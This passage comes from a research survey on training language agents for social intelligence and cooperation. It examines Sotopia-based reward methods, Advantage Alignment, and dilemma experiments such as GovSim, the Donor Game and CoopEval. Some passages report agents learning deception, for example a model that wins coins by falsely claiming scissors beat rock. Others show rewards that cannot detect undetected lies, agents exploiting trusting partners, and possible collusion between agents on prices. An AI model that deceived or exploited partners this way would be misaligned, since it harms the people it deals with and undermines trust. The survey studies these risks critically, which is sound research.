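### Credit for a single utterance

Sotopia-π scores whole conversations, so it trains the model to imitate even the empty remarks in a successful one. Yu and colleagues argue that this is a worse problem in conversation than in mathematics, where a correct answer usually requires correct steps. A conversation can fail despite a good remark, or succeed partly because of a bad one. Their example of the latter is a negotiating agent who gets a better deal by making a misleading claim. Other remarks build rapport or keep the conversation going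 without directly advancing the goal.

Their method assigns a reward to each utterance after the conversation has ended. GPT-4o reads the complete episode $\tau$ and rates how much each utterance $a_t$ contributed, as a number $\mathcal{A}(a_t,\tau)$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$r_t = G \cdot \mathcal{A}(a_t,\tau)$$

where $G$ is the agent's score for the episode. The best remark in a failed conversation still earns something, but less than it would have earned in a successful one.

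They calculate such a reward separately for the goal, the relationship and knowledge. Within each dimension $d$ they rescale the values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and then take the average:

$$s_d = \frac{r_{t,d}-L_d}{H_d-L_d}, \qquad \text{reward} = \frac{s_{\text{goal}}+s_{\text{rel}}+s_{\text{know}}}{3}$$

Here $r_{t,d}$ is the utterance's reward in dimension $d$, and $L_d$ and $H_d$ are the lowest and highest such rewards, which must be taken from more than one conversation. If they came from a single conversation, $G$ would multiply every value and cancel out of the fraction. The fraction would then be the same for the best remark in a conversation that went badly as for the best remark in one that went well.

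Suppose Sam wants Mia to join a trip. In one conversation she agrees, and the judge scores Sam 8 on his goal, 4 on the relationship and 6 on knowledge. In another she refuses, and his scores are 2, 2 and 3. The table shows how four of his remarks are scored, using invented figures. Each product is the episode score times the remark's contribution, and arrows show the rescaling.

| Sam's remark | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge | Reward |
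|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what puts her off (she later agrees) | 8 × 0.5 = 4 → 0.43 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 → 0.50 | 6 × 1 = 6 → 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Offers a lift when she mentions the train fare | 8 × 1 = 8 → 1.00 | 4 × 1 = 4 → 1.00 | 6 × 0 = 0 → 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Claims, falsely, that only one place is left | 8 × 1 = 8 → 1.00 | 4 × 0 = 0 → 0.00 | 6 × 0 = 0 → 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Asks what puts her off (she later refuses) | 2 × 0.5 = 1 → 0.00 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 → 0.25 | 3 × 1 = 3 → 0.50 | 0.25 |

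The same question receives a reward of 0.64 in one conversation and 0.25 in the other. If only the goal counted, the lie would receive as much as the offer of a lift. Averaging the scores gives the lie half the offer's reward, but only because GPT-4o gave the lie no credit for the relationship. If GPT-4o had classified the remark as friendly encouragement and given it full relationship credit, the lie would have received 0.67, the same as the honest offer. Whether the training discourages deception therefore depends on whether the labelling model detects it. Yu and colleagues also justify including the relationship on the grounds that it helps the agent reach its goal, not out of concern for the partner.

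These labels depend on the whole conversation, which doesn't exist yet when the model is choosing what to say. Yu and colleagues therefore train a second model, the reward model, to estimate how well a proposed utterance will turn out. It predicts the label from the utterance and the conversation so far, and training minimises the squared difference between the prediction and the label.

The policy, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, starts with behaviour cloning on conversations between GPT models and continues with GRPO on single turns. For each GRPO group, the policy proposes several utterances for the same point in a conversation, and the reward model scores them. The partner never replies to these utterances during the update, so the policy learns about other people's reactions through the reward model, which was trained on conversations in which GPT played both sides.

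With GPT-4o as both partner and judge, the trained model scored 7.17 on the hard scenarios, and GPT-4o scored 6.97. On the full set, the trained model scored 8.31 and GPT-4o 8.19, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with 8.42. Yu and colleagues argue that a model that only imitated GPT-4o could at best have equalled it, which is a reasonable argument that the trained model learned something more. It is unclear what the model learned, because GPT-4o also wrote the reward labels, and a model can beat GPT-4o on this test by learning what GPT-4o rates highly.

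The comparisons between versions of the method are more informative. All the scores are for goal completion on the hard scenarios, but the partner was a behaviour-cloned model instead of GPT-4o, so they can't be compared with the 7.17.

| Training | Goal completion |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning only | 6.76 |
| Whole goal score given to every utterance | 5.61 |
| Goal credit per utterance | 7.21 |
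| Relationship credit per utterance | 7.24 |
| Knowledge credit per utterance | 6.93 |
| Average of all three | 7.81 |
| Average of all three, labelled without seeing later turns | 6.69 |

Giving every remark the score of the whole conversation made the model worse than it had been after cloning, which supports the claim that this score is a poor guide to single remarks. The last two rows are the best evidence in this work for the value of interaction. Training on GPT-4o's judgements did not improve the model when GPT-4o judged each remark from the preceding conversation alone, but the same procedure raised its score by about a point when GPT-4o could also see how the conversation turned out. The useful information was in what followed the remark, including the partner's response, and GPT-4o's general sense of good conversation could not replace it.

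Training on the relationship alone raised the goal score as much as training on the goal did. A defender of the view can take this as a sign that both depend on the same ability, since an agent that gets on with people also gets things done. The result could also come from the judge, because GPT-4o may rate pleasant conversations more highly on every dimension. Yu and colleagues report that the improvement persisted with five different judges and five different partners, and that human raters also preferred the full method, though by a smaller margin. A quirk of one judge is therefore an unlikely explanation, but different language models may share a bias toward pleasant conversation.

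*SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent refinement, also credits single utterances but bases the credit on Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Each contributor gets the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the contributions could arrive. Suppose Sam's question achieves nothing by itself, the offer of a lift is worth 2 by itself, and together they are worth 8. The question adds 0 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its credit is 3. The offer adds 2 or 8, so its credit is 5. A question that only makes another utterance more effective therefore still gets credit, which matters if an agent comes to understand somebody by asking.

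### Later methods

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-Ω*, improved the conversations that the small model imitates. They noticed that when GPT-4 talks to itself, the goal scores barely rise after the first few turns because both sides keep restating their positions. A model trained to imitate these conversations learns to get stuck in the same way. They therefore gave the expert model, Qwen2.5-72B, a procedure from negotiation theory for scenes where it made little progress. The model lists its priorities and how much each matters, guesses the same for its partner, looks for things that matter more to one side than to the other, and then makes and revises proposals. In milder conflicts, a prompt to take the other's perspective was enough. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting conversations scored 8.07 across all tasks, compared with the 7.62 published for GPT-4.

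Defenders of the view use "understanding" to mean something close to guessing what the partner values. But in this method the expert makes that guess while producing the training data, so the small model may learn to talk like a good negotiator without making one itself.

Zhang and colleagues also found a problem with the goal score. Agents that repeated themselves almost word for word, or went off topic after two rounds, could still receive a full score. GPT-4 repeated itself too, and its score didn't fall and sometimes rose. So they proposed separate measures of variety and relevance. If an agent can score 10 while ignoring most of what its partner says, a high score is weak evidence that it paid attention to its partner.

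Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, focused training on the part of a conversation that went wrong. They built on direct preference optimisation, which makes the better of two responses more likely relative to the worse. When their agent scored below 7 on its goal, GPT-4o identified the turn where it had gone wrong, and the agent replayed the conversation from there five times. GPT-4o then picked out the stretch of the best replay that had made the difference. The training compared only this stretch with an equally long one from the original, so pleasantries before and after no longer counted as good or bad. The method raised the goal score of a cloned Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 7.53 to 8.13 with GPT-4o as partner, and from 7.81 to 8.56 in conversation with itself. GPT-4o scored 7.90.

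One of their side findings was that imitation through cloning alone slightly lowered the Llama model's goal score with GPT-4o, from 7.70 to 7.53, because the clone had become too easy to persuade. GPT-4 had lost points against people in 2023 for the same reason.

Because relationship scores rose along with goal scores, Ma and colleagues conclude that their agents had gained social intelligence and were not getting their way through threats or deception. This argument is fairly good for threats, which would show in the relationship score, but much weaker for deception, because an undetected lie leaves the relationship looking fine. Ma and colleagues had also picked the best replay by its goal and relationship scores, so some improvement in both was to be expected.

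*Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to choose how much to reason before replying. The model has four modes. It answers at once in the first, and considers its partner's intention and its own style of speaking in the second. In the third it also reviews the conversation, its goal and its strategy, and in the fourth it simulates several strategies and the likely outcome of each. The training algorithm, adaptive mode policy optimisation (AMPO), adds a comparison between modes to GRPO's comparison between responses. It favours the mode with the higher average reward or, if all responses earn the same reward, the mode with the shorter output.

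AMPO reached 7.50 on the hard scenarios with Qwen2.5-7B and 7.68 with Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-4o as partner and judge. Ordinary GRPO on the same modes reached 7.20 and 7.30 and used around 40% more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The 15.6% improvement over GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues highlight comes from the Llama model talking to itself. With GPT-4o as the partner, the improvement is about 10%. Yu and colleagues object to a direct comparison with their own 7.17 because their model writes its utterance without reasoning first.

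The trained model used its deepest mode in 53% of the first four turns and mostly answered directly near the end, when the goals were largely settled. It also reasoned more in conversations where neither side was succeeding. When models restricted to a single mode conversed with themselves, their scores on the hard scenarios rose with the depth of the mode, from 7.08 for immediate answers to 7.62 for the deepest. This partly supports the view, because the deeper modes involve thinking about the partner. General reasoning ability didn't help by itself. OpenAI's o1 scored 6.65 and DeepSeek-R1 6.20, both below GPT-4o, and Wang and colleagues found that such models tended to lose track of the social goal and reason in circles. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may well behave differently.

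The most recent method takes the partner's time into account. In September 2026, Gong, Xu and colleagues observed in *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* that a short message can be wasteful if it leaves the partner with questions. For each utterance by a 4-billion-parameter student, a larger model writes two alternatives. One says the same thing more briefly, and the other may change the strategy, for instance by accepting a constraint the partner has mentioned. A simulated partner then answers the original and both alternatives. The software estimates how much each reply supports the student's goal by measuring how much the exchange raises the probability the student assigns to the text of that goal. It selects the alternative with the most support per token. The larger model sees this alternative while it scores the student's original words, and the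 student learns from those scores.

The student's goal score rose from 4.33 to 5.61 on all tasks and from 3.46 to 4.37 on the hard ones. It used slightly fewer tokens than before, although its conversations were about one turn longer. These scores look low beside the earlier ones because Gong and colleagues used a newer judge, DeepSeek-v4-pro, and a small partner model. They gave the published Sotopia-RL model the same test, and it scored 4.79 on all tasks and 3.00 on the hard ones, below the untrained student's 3.46. The underlying models differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, but it shows that the older model, which beat GPT-4o in the original experiment, isn't strong in every setting.

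Gong and colleagues' results also weaken the evidence for the link between goals and relationships on which Ma and colleagues rely. On the hard scenarios, a student trained with Ma and colleagues' segment method had a goal score of 3.54 and a relationship score of +0.34. The student trained for efficiency had a higher goal score, 4.37, but slightly damaged the relationship on average, with a score of −0.49. Gong and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that pursuing a goal efficiently is not the same as behaving appropriately, and that their measure can overlook coercion and unreliable promises.

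They also tested the student, without further training, on AgentSense, a different collection of social scenes with its own scoring. It achieved its goals in 54.2% of episodes, up from 48.4% before training, so something it had learned was useful beyond Sotopia. But a version that had learned from the larger model's word-by-word feedback, without the revisions or the partner's trial replies, reached 54.6%. The skill that carried over may therefore have come mainly from the larger model, and little from testing remarks on a partner.

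## The view that agents can learn cooperative values from one another

Sotopia's goal score rewards an agent for getting what it wants, and the partner's interests count only as far as they affect the judge's other ratings. Some researchers hope that agents can also learn from one another to cooperate, as people apparently did. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, point out that human norms of reciprocity developed over a long time as culture and genes influenced each other, without anyone programming them. If agents interact under similar conditions, they might develop similar norms.

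### Why cooperation pays among people

Repeated meetings give even selfish people a reason to cooperate. The Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier pays 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 5 for defecting alone. Suppose that each round is followed by another with probability $\delta$, and that the partner cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever. Steady cooperation is at least as good as defection if

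$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 5+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \delta\ge\tfrac12$$

At $\delta = 0.8$, a cooperator can expect 15 points and a defector only 9. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recall the computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in which a strategy called tit-for-tat did particularly well. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move.

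Reputation extends this logic to people who will never meet again. Somebody who gives up $c$ to provide a stranger with a benefit $b$ may gain from it if others hear of it and help him later. In a model by Nowak and Sigmund, helping only those with a good record is stable against free riders when $qb > c$, where $q$ is the probability of knowing the record. If $b$ is twice $c$, people need to know the record more than half the time. People can also choose whom to deal with, so a known cheat runs out of partners. But the main experiments with language-model agents assign the partners, so they provide little evidence about this choice.

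None of this yet involves values. The hope is that an agent rewarded for cooperating in thousands of different situations might acquire a general habit of considering others, because such a habit is simpler than working out each time whether cheating would benefit it. Similarly, many people tip in restaurants they will never visit again. But the same rewards would reinforce a habit of cooperating only when somebody can retaliate or is watching, and the two habits would look the same in training.

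### Stable Alignment, an early attempt

In *Training Socially Aligned Language Models on Simulated Social Interactions*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) argued that language models learn values in isolation, by copying text, whereas people learn them by seeing how others react to what they say. They called their method Stable Alignment. The conference version, *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society* (2024), describes three simulated societies, each with 100 agents on a ten-by-ten grid. Two ran on older OpenAI models and one on GPT-4.

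An agent drafts an answer to one of 9,662 questions on controversial or risky topics. Its neighbours rate the draft and explain their ratings, and the agent revises it. The software also retrieves the agent's earlier answers to similar questions to keep its opinions consistent. Separate observers, played by ChatGPT, rate each answer for how well it fits social values and how engaging it is. The simulation ends when the product of these two ratings stops rising. Because the ratings are multiplied, a safe but empty refusal can't score very well.

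Liu and colleagues turned the record into 169,000 training examples for Alpaca, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Alpaca first learned from sets of differently rated answers to the same question. It then learned to write the kind of feedback that the neighbours had given, and finally to take a bad answer, criticise it and write a better one. When the model learned from rated answers, training minimised

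$$J = J_{\text{best}} + \lambda\sum_{i\neq\text{best}}\max\{J_{\text{best}}-J_i+(r_{\text{best}}-r_i)M,\;0\}$$

where $J_i$ is the model's loss on answer $i$, which is lower the more probable the model finds that answer, and $r_i$ is the answer's rating. $M$ and $\lambda$ are constants. Suppose the best answer has a rating of 7 and a loss of 1.2, a poor one has a rating of 3 and a loss of 1.3, and $M$ is 0.1. The formula demands a gap in loss of $4 \times 0.1 = 0.4$, but the actual gap is only 0.1, so the model pays a penalty of 0.3 (times $\lambda$) until it finds the poor answer sufficiently less probable. The worse the rating, the larger the gap has to be.

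Liu and colleagues report that the method beat existing methods on six benchmarks, which cover moral choices, truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on feedback and revisions helped particularly against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. This is not very surprising, because the jailbreak test added a bad answer to each question, and the last stage of training had taught the model to respond to a bad answer with a better one.

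The neighbours had no conflict of interest, and an agent gave up nothing by answering well. A written rule gave them all the same incentive to improve their answers. The small model mostly learned which answers larger models approve of, and Liu and colleagues compare their results to earlier work in which small models became safer by imitating large ones.

Later methods moved away from a society of peers. A survey, *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024), describes how the approach was extended to longer conversations between characters with social goals. The Sotopia-π team used this method, and their model also became less toxic in the one scene that tested its safety. *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (2024) presents MATRIX, in which a single model plays everyone whom a user's request might affect. The model simulates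 the consequences, summarises them and uses the summary when it answers. Unlike a social dilemma, these methods give an agent little reason to be selfish.

### What ordinary reinforcement learning does in a social dilemma

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models in three two-player dilemmas. The first was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B so that the models wouldn't recognise it. In the second, the players divided hats, books and balls whose values were public. The third, Trust-and-Split, added conversation.

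In Trust-and-Split, each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, then both claim a number of coins at the same time. If the claims total more than the ten available coins, the software divides the coins in proportion to the claims.

Over many rounds, both players do best if they reveal their hands honestly and let the winner take all ten coins. The winner then earns 100 points and the loser nothing, and since the hands vary, each averages 50 a round. But the loser can always gain 5 points by claiming all ten coins too. Each player then gets five coins, worth 50 points to the winner and 5 to the loser, and the average falls to 27.5.

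Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by self-play, using a version of GRPO that rewarded each player only for its own points. The models ended up greedy in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they started out fairly cooperative but stopped cooperating during training. In Trust-and-Split, they still told each other their hands truthfully, but both then claimed all the coins, so their honesty no longer helped either player.

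The algorithm treats the partner as part of a fixed environment. If the partner will make the same next move regardless, an agent does better by claiming more, and both copies learn this at the same time. Repetition made cooperation worthwhile in principle, but the models still didn't learn to cooperate. This result counts against the simplest version of the view, that agents will learn to cooperate if they meet often enough.

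### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues then adapted Advantage Alignment, an algorithm that Duque and colleagues had developed for small neural networks. An action's advantage $A_t$ is how much better it turned out, later rewards included, than the agent could have expected in that situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a term that also contains the partner's:

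$$\tilde A^1_t = A^1_t+\beta\gamma\,A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k$$

The superscript 1 refers to the agent and 2 to its partner. The sum covers the agent's advantages in earlier steps, $\gamma$ is a discount that gives recent steps more weight, and $\beta$ scales the whole term.

In this invented example, Alice and Bob play two rounds, with $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both set to 1. If Alice cooperates in round 2, she loses 1 point of advantage and Bob gains 2. If she defects, she gains 1 and he loses 2. The table shows the credit for her second move, depending on whether round 1 went well for her.

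| Round 1 for Alice | Her move in round 2 | Own advantage | Added term | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob cooperated, +2 | Cooperate | −1 | 2 × 2 = +4 | +3 |
| Bob cooperated, +2 | Defect | +1 | −2 × 2 = −4 | −3 |
| Bob defected, −2 | Cooperate | −1 | 2 × −2 = −4 | −5 |
| Bob defected, −2 | Defect | +1 | −2 × −2 = +4 | +5 |

Alice would learn to defect in both cases with the ordinary rule, but with the added term she learns to help Bob after he has treated her well and to hurt him after he has treated her badly. The term is zero in round 1 because there is no past. But her own advantage includes later rewards, so once Bob reciprocates too, cooperating in round 1 earns her more reward than defecting.

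The added term is derived from Alice's self-interest, even though it looks like concern for Bob. The derivation assumes that Bob tends to choose whatever rewards him well, so Alice can influence his choices by making some more rewarding than others.

Two practical changes made the method work for language models. First, the agent sometimes plays against older versions of itself, since an agent that only meets its latest version can forget how to deal with other opponents. Second, as in GRPO, the software compares each game only with games that start from the same random draw of hands or values, so luck in the draw doesn't count as skill.

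The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split for Qwen2.5-7B, over eight training runs. The "generous" agents had learned to maximise the sum of both players' points.

| First agent | Partner | First agent's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Generous | Generous | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Generous | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
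| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Generous agents do best among themselves and worst against a greedy partner. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gain somewhat less from cooperation but are better protected against greedy partners. In one game that Piche and colleagues present, such an agent responds to a greedy claim by becoming greedy itself, then cooperates again two rounds later, after its partner does.

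A fixed greedy opponent is a fairly easy test because, unlike an opponent that learns, it can't search for weaknesses. Piche and colleagues therefore trained a new 7-billion-parameter model against partners that did not learn. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model running with little reasoning, the new model began to win after about 50 training steps. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and asked for fewer coins. Against an Advantage Alignment agent, the new model found no such weakness and learned to cooperate.

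The method is still fragile. In two of the eight runs, the agents ended up greedy. Piche and colleagues tried only one model from another family, Olmo 3, and it began to produce malformed text in all three of its runs, although they hadn't adjusted the settings for it. They tested only two-player games.

It is also doubtful that these agents learned cooperation from one another, because their reciprocity came from the formula and their partners only supplied the experience. When Piche and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero and kept everything else the same, every run became greedy, even with the older versions as partners.

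### Cooperation without training

Other studies leave the model's weights fixed and change the situation or the prompt. They show which conditions make existing models cooperate, but they can't show that models learn values from interacting.

GovSim, the simulation in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), tests whether agents can share a resource without exhausting it. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), it has three scenarios, and each simulation has five agents running on the same model. A hypothetical lake illustrates the problem. It holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever is left at the end of each month doubles, up to 100 tonnes. Five fishers can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 15, 25 tonnes remain, and the lake recovers to only 50.

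Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested exhausted the resource, and the best had a survival rate below 54%. When the agents couldn't talk to each other, they overused the resource by 22%. The resource lasted four months longer when the prompt also told agents the sustainable amount and that there would be less next month if everyone took more than that. This addition didn't ask anyone to be kind, so the agents may have lacked foresight more than goodwill, which is also how Piatti and colleagues interpret the failures.

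Vallinder and Hughes studied reputation using a Donor Game in which each of 12 agents starts with 10 units. In every round, half of them can give some of their units to a partner, who receives twice the amount given. No two agents meet twice, so a gift can only benefit the donor through a third party. The donor sees what the recipient gave in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before that, and so on for up to three steps. After 12 rounds, the richer half survive, and six new agents receive the survivors' strategies as advice for writing their own. This continues for ten generations.

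The three models tested, all from 2024, gave different results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's groups became more generous on average, Gemini 1.5 Flash's changed little, and GPT-4o's became less generous in all five runs. One GPT-4o strategy from the first generation opened with a gift of 20%, while one from the tenth opened with 6%. In the best Claude run, the more generous agents were more likely to survive in six of the ten generations, which suggests that the others were rewarding them.

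Whether Claude agents sustained cooperation depended heavily on how generous the first generation was. In the two of five runs where cooperation failed, first-generation agents gave an average of 44% and 47% of their units, compared with 50 to 54% in the other three. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that groups starting below some threshold will end up in mutual defection. They also noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, whereas new GPT-4o agents were less generous. If that pattern is real, part of the trend comes from each model's own tendencies rather than from what the agents pass on.

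The records clearly mattered, because when donors could see only one step back, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and Gemini's small gains disappeared. In another version, a donor could spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini agents did this in 14% of encounters and impoverished everyone. Claude's groups became richer, although they punished in only 0.06% of encounters. The threat of punishment may have been enough to produce this gain, but it may also be due to chance, since there were five runs and they varied so much.

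*The Energy Society* studies direct help among five small models, from 4 to 9 billion parameters. The models spend energy on every token they generate and earn it back by answering exam questions. A model that runs out is deactivated until another donates energy to it. The two larger models use more energy per token, and in the main experiment both ran out in every run.

Agents told to maximise their own energy never donated in the main experiment, although the same five met for 30 rounds and could see one another's recent actions. When told instead to maximise the group's total, agents did donate. One of the small models spent 29% of its actions on donations, almost all donations went to the two large models, and the small model was itself deactivated at least once in two of the five runs. The agents were following an instruction, which explains what looks like self-sacrifice, and they followed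 it poorly, since each of them now spent more energy than it earned. Reciprocity didn't arise under the selfish instruction, possibly because the large models were unlikely to repay donations.

Agents coordinated better when they could talk and recommend actions to each other before choosing. Without this step, under both instructions, they picked the same question far more often and had to split the reward. Agents with the selfish goal were also more likely to recommend the same question to several others while avoiding it themselves. Agents could also sabotage a question, but only one model did so, four times in all.

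### Which mechanisms work

In the widest comparison, Tewolde and colleagues ran six models through four social dilemmas and told each model to maximise its own points. Without any further arrangement, the newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, all defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

The researchers then added one mechanism at a time. With repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 0.8 after each round. With reputation, partners change and each player sees the new partner's record. A simpler version of the record covers only the partner's own games, while a fuller one also includes the records of the partner's past opponents. With mediation, players can delegate their decision to a mediator that follows a public plan, such as cooperating if everyone has delegated and defecting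 otherwise. With a contract, players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

A contract can remove the dilemma. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players agree that a lone defector must give the other player 2. The defector then ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does. The models proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use.

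In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows what happens when the better-scoring models gradually replace the others in the population, which can't be calculated for reputation.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of the six models | After replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own games | 0.32 | – |
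| Reputation, including partners' partners | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediators worked best, but both need someone to enforce the arrangement. Repetition needs no enforcement, and it worked almost as well once the weaker players had been replaced. The replacement changed the mix of models by removing those that often played badly, such as GPT-4o, but no model learned anything during it.

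Reputation worked much less well than it does among people. The models punished partners who had just defected, but they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Extra information made things worse, though it had helped in the Donor Game. This may be partly because the Donor Game gave agents ten generations to pass on ways of using the records, while Tewolde and colleagues expected the models to use them at once. The two experiments also differ in many other ways.

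### Cooperation with unfamiliar partners

All the agents in a Donor Game group run on the same model, so their cooperation might depend, as in self-play, on shared habits that an outsider doesn't have. The Concordia contest tested this directly (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*). Twenty-five teams submitted agents that all ran on Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams could change only the code around the model, such as the memory and the prompts.

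Across five kinds of scenario, the agents haggled over fruit, agreed on a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between two villages, and played social dilemmas as contestants in a reality show. In some tests, most of the group were copies of the submitted agent and a few were outsiders, which showed whether its way of cooperating still worked when others behaved differently. In other tests, the agent was the newcomer and had to recognise the majority's customs. The final round used scenarios and partners that the teams hadn't seen.

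The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents clearly beat the organisers' own baseline. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several teams reported that their agents had done much better in the development phase, probably because the teams had tuned them to the scenarios they knew. Smith and colleagues accept that this is possible, and they tested only one rather small model. Cooperation transferred poorly in these results from 2024, but stronger models might do better.

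The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their estimated ability to persuade. In many of these scenarios, an agent can succeed only by persuading others to cooperate. A high score could therefore reflect a wish to cooperate, skill at getting others to cooperate, or both.

### Conditional strategy or value

If agents had acquired prosocial values, they should still cooperate to some extent without repetition, reputation or punishment. The CoopEval results are evidence against this, since the same models that cooperated under a contract or in repeated games almost always defected without either. A judge model classified their reasoning as mostly about strategy and their own points. They rarely expressed concern for the others' welfare, even in games where cooperating meant giving up only a few points.

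However, Tewolde and colleagues had told the models to maximise their own points. A model may treat such an instruction as part of a game, just as a person who plays Monopoly ruthlessly may be kind the rest of the time. In *The Energy Society*, changing one sentence in the prompt was enough to turn donations on or off. These experiments show what the models do when asked to be selfish, but not what they would do if given no goal.

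Agents trained with Advantage Alignment learned to take advantage of partners who always cooperate and never retaliate. An agent that cared about such a partner would have no reason to take more than a fair share. In the game with hats, books and balls, the trained agents averaged 134 points against unconditional cooperators and left them 103. A pure defector exploits these partners more, taking 142 and leaving 68. But when the trained agents played copies of themselves, which could retaliate, they settled for about 110 each.

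A direct test would train agents in a setting with repetition or reputation, then compare them with the untrained model in a single anonymous encounter that both know is the last. Tewolde and colleagues ran their conditions separately and never removed a mechanism from a group that had grown used to it. Vallinder and Hughes concealed the number of rounds so that agents couldn't change their behaviour at the end. This made sense for studying reciprocity, but it meant the experiment couldn't show whether agents would stop cooperating once they had nothing more to gain from it.

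The models also don't consistently follow self-interest. In repeated games, changing the probability of another round between 0.7 and 0.9 made little difference to how much they cooperated. In games with reputation, they cooperated more when another round was less likely, the opposite of what self-interest predicts. Some of their cooperation may be a learned response to games that resemble those in their training data, rather than a careful strategy or a value.

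Defenders of the view can reply that conditional cooperation is worth having even if it doesn't come from concern for others. The generous agents in Trust-and-Split, which come closest to caring about both players, scored 17.5 points while a greedy partner scored 50.6. Because they reward greed, a partner that can learn would become greedier by playing with them. The Advantage Alignment agents instead led a selfish learner to cooperate. The theory of reputation also supports this reply. When no cheats are around, people who help everyone do no worse than people who help selectively, so nothing stops them from spreading through the population. Once they are common, cheats do well again, so a community of cooperators depends on members who sometimes refuse to help.

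This kind of cooperation protects only those who can reward or punish the agent, or whose treatment others will hear about. Somebody who can't tell that an agent has cheated him doesn't benefit from its reciprocity. Agents that reliably reward each other can also do so at the expense of everyone else. Vallinder and Hughes give the example of agents for competing firms agreeing to keep prices high. Such a cartel would be more stable if the agents dealt with each other repeatedly and remembered who broke the last agreement.

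## The view that such training mainly strengthens influence over others

The third view starts from the problem that a partner can't punish a deception he doesn't notice, so the agent that deceived him keeps its full reward. In most of the training described so far, an agent earns its reward when somebody else agrees, concedes or votes in a certain way, so training should strengthen whatever brings that about. Understanding the partner and treating him well may both help, but on this view they are incidental to the persuasive skill being rewarded.

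Some earlier results support this view. The model that Piche and colleagues trained against a larger opponent won coins by claiming that scissors beat rock. Werewolf rewards players for concealing who they are. Yu and colleagues observed that a misleading claim can improve a negotiator's deal.

### Where truth enters the reward

Suppose an agent sends a message $m$, the partner responds with an action $a$, and the reward $R(a)$ depends only on that action. Training then pushes the agent towards messages with a high expected reward,

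$$J(m)=\sum_a P(a\mid m)\,R(a)$$

The truth of the message and the partner's welfare affect this formula only through $P(a\mid m)$, the probability that the message leads to each response. If an honest pitch sells a used car 50% of the time and an exaggerated one 56%, training favours exaggeration, but it would favour honesty if the honest pitch sold better. The argument therefore predicts indifference to truth, with the amount of deception depending on what convinces the partner.

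The calculation changes if the buyer can discover the exaggeration. Suppose this happens with probability $q$ before the episode ends, and the seller then loses the equivalent of $c$ sales. Exaggerating is better for the seller as long as $0.06 > qc$. If a discovery loses the seller half a sale and happens one time in ten, the expected loss is 0.05, so exaggerating is still slightly better. If it happens one time in five, the expected loss is 0.10 and honesty is better. Researchers can also reward honesty directly, but then they need a judge that recognises dishonesty.

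### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training for popularity makes a model less honest. Two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou prompted the models to stay faithful to these sources.

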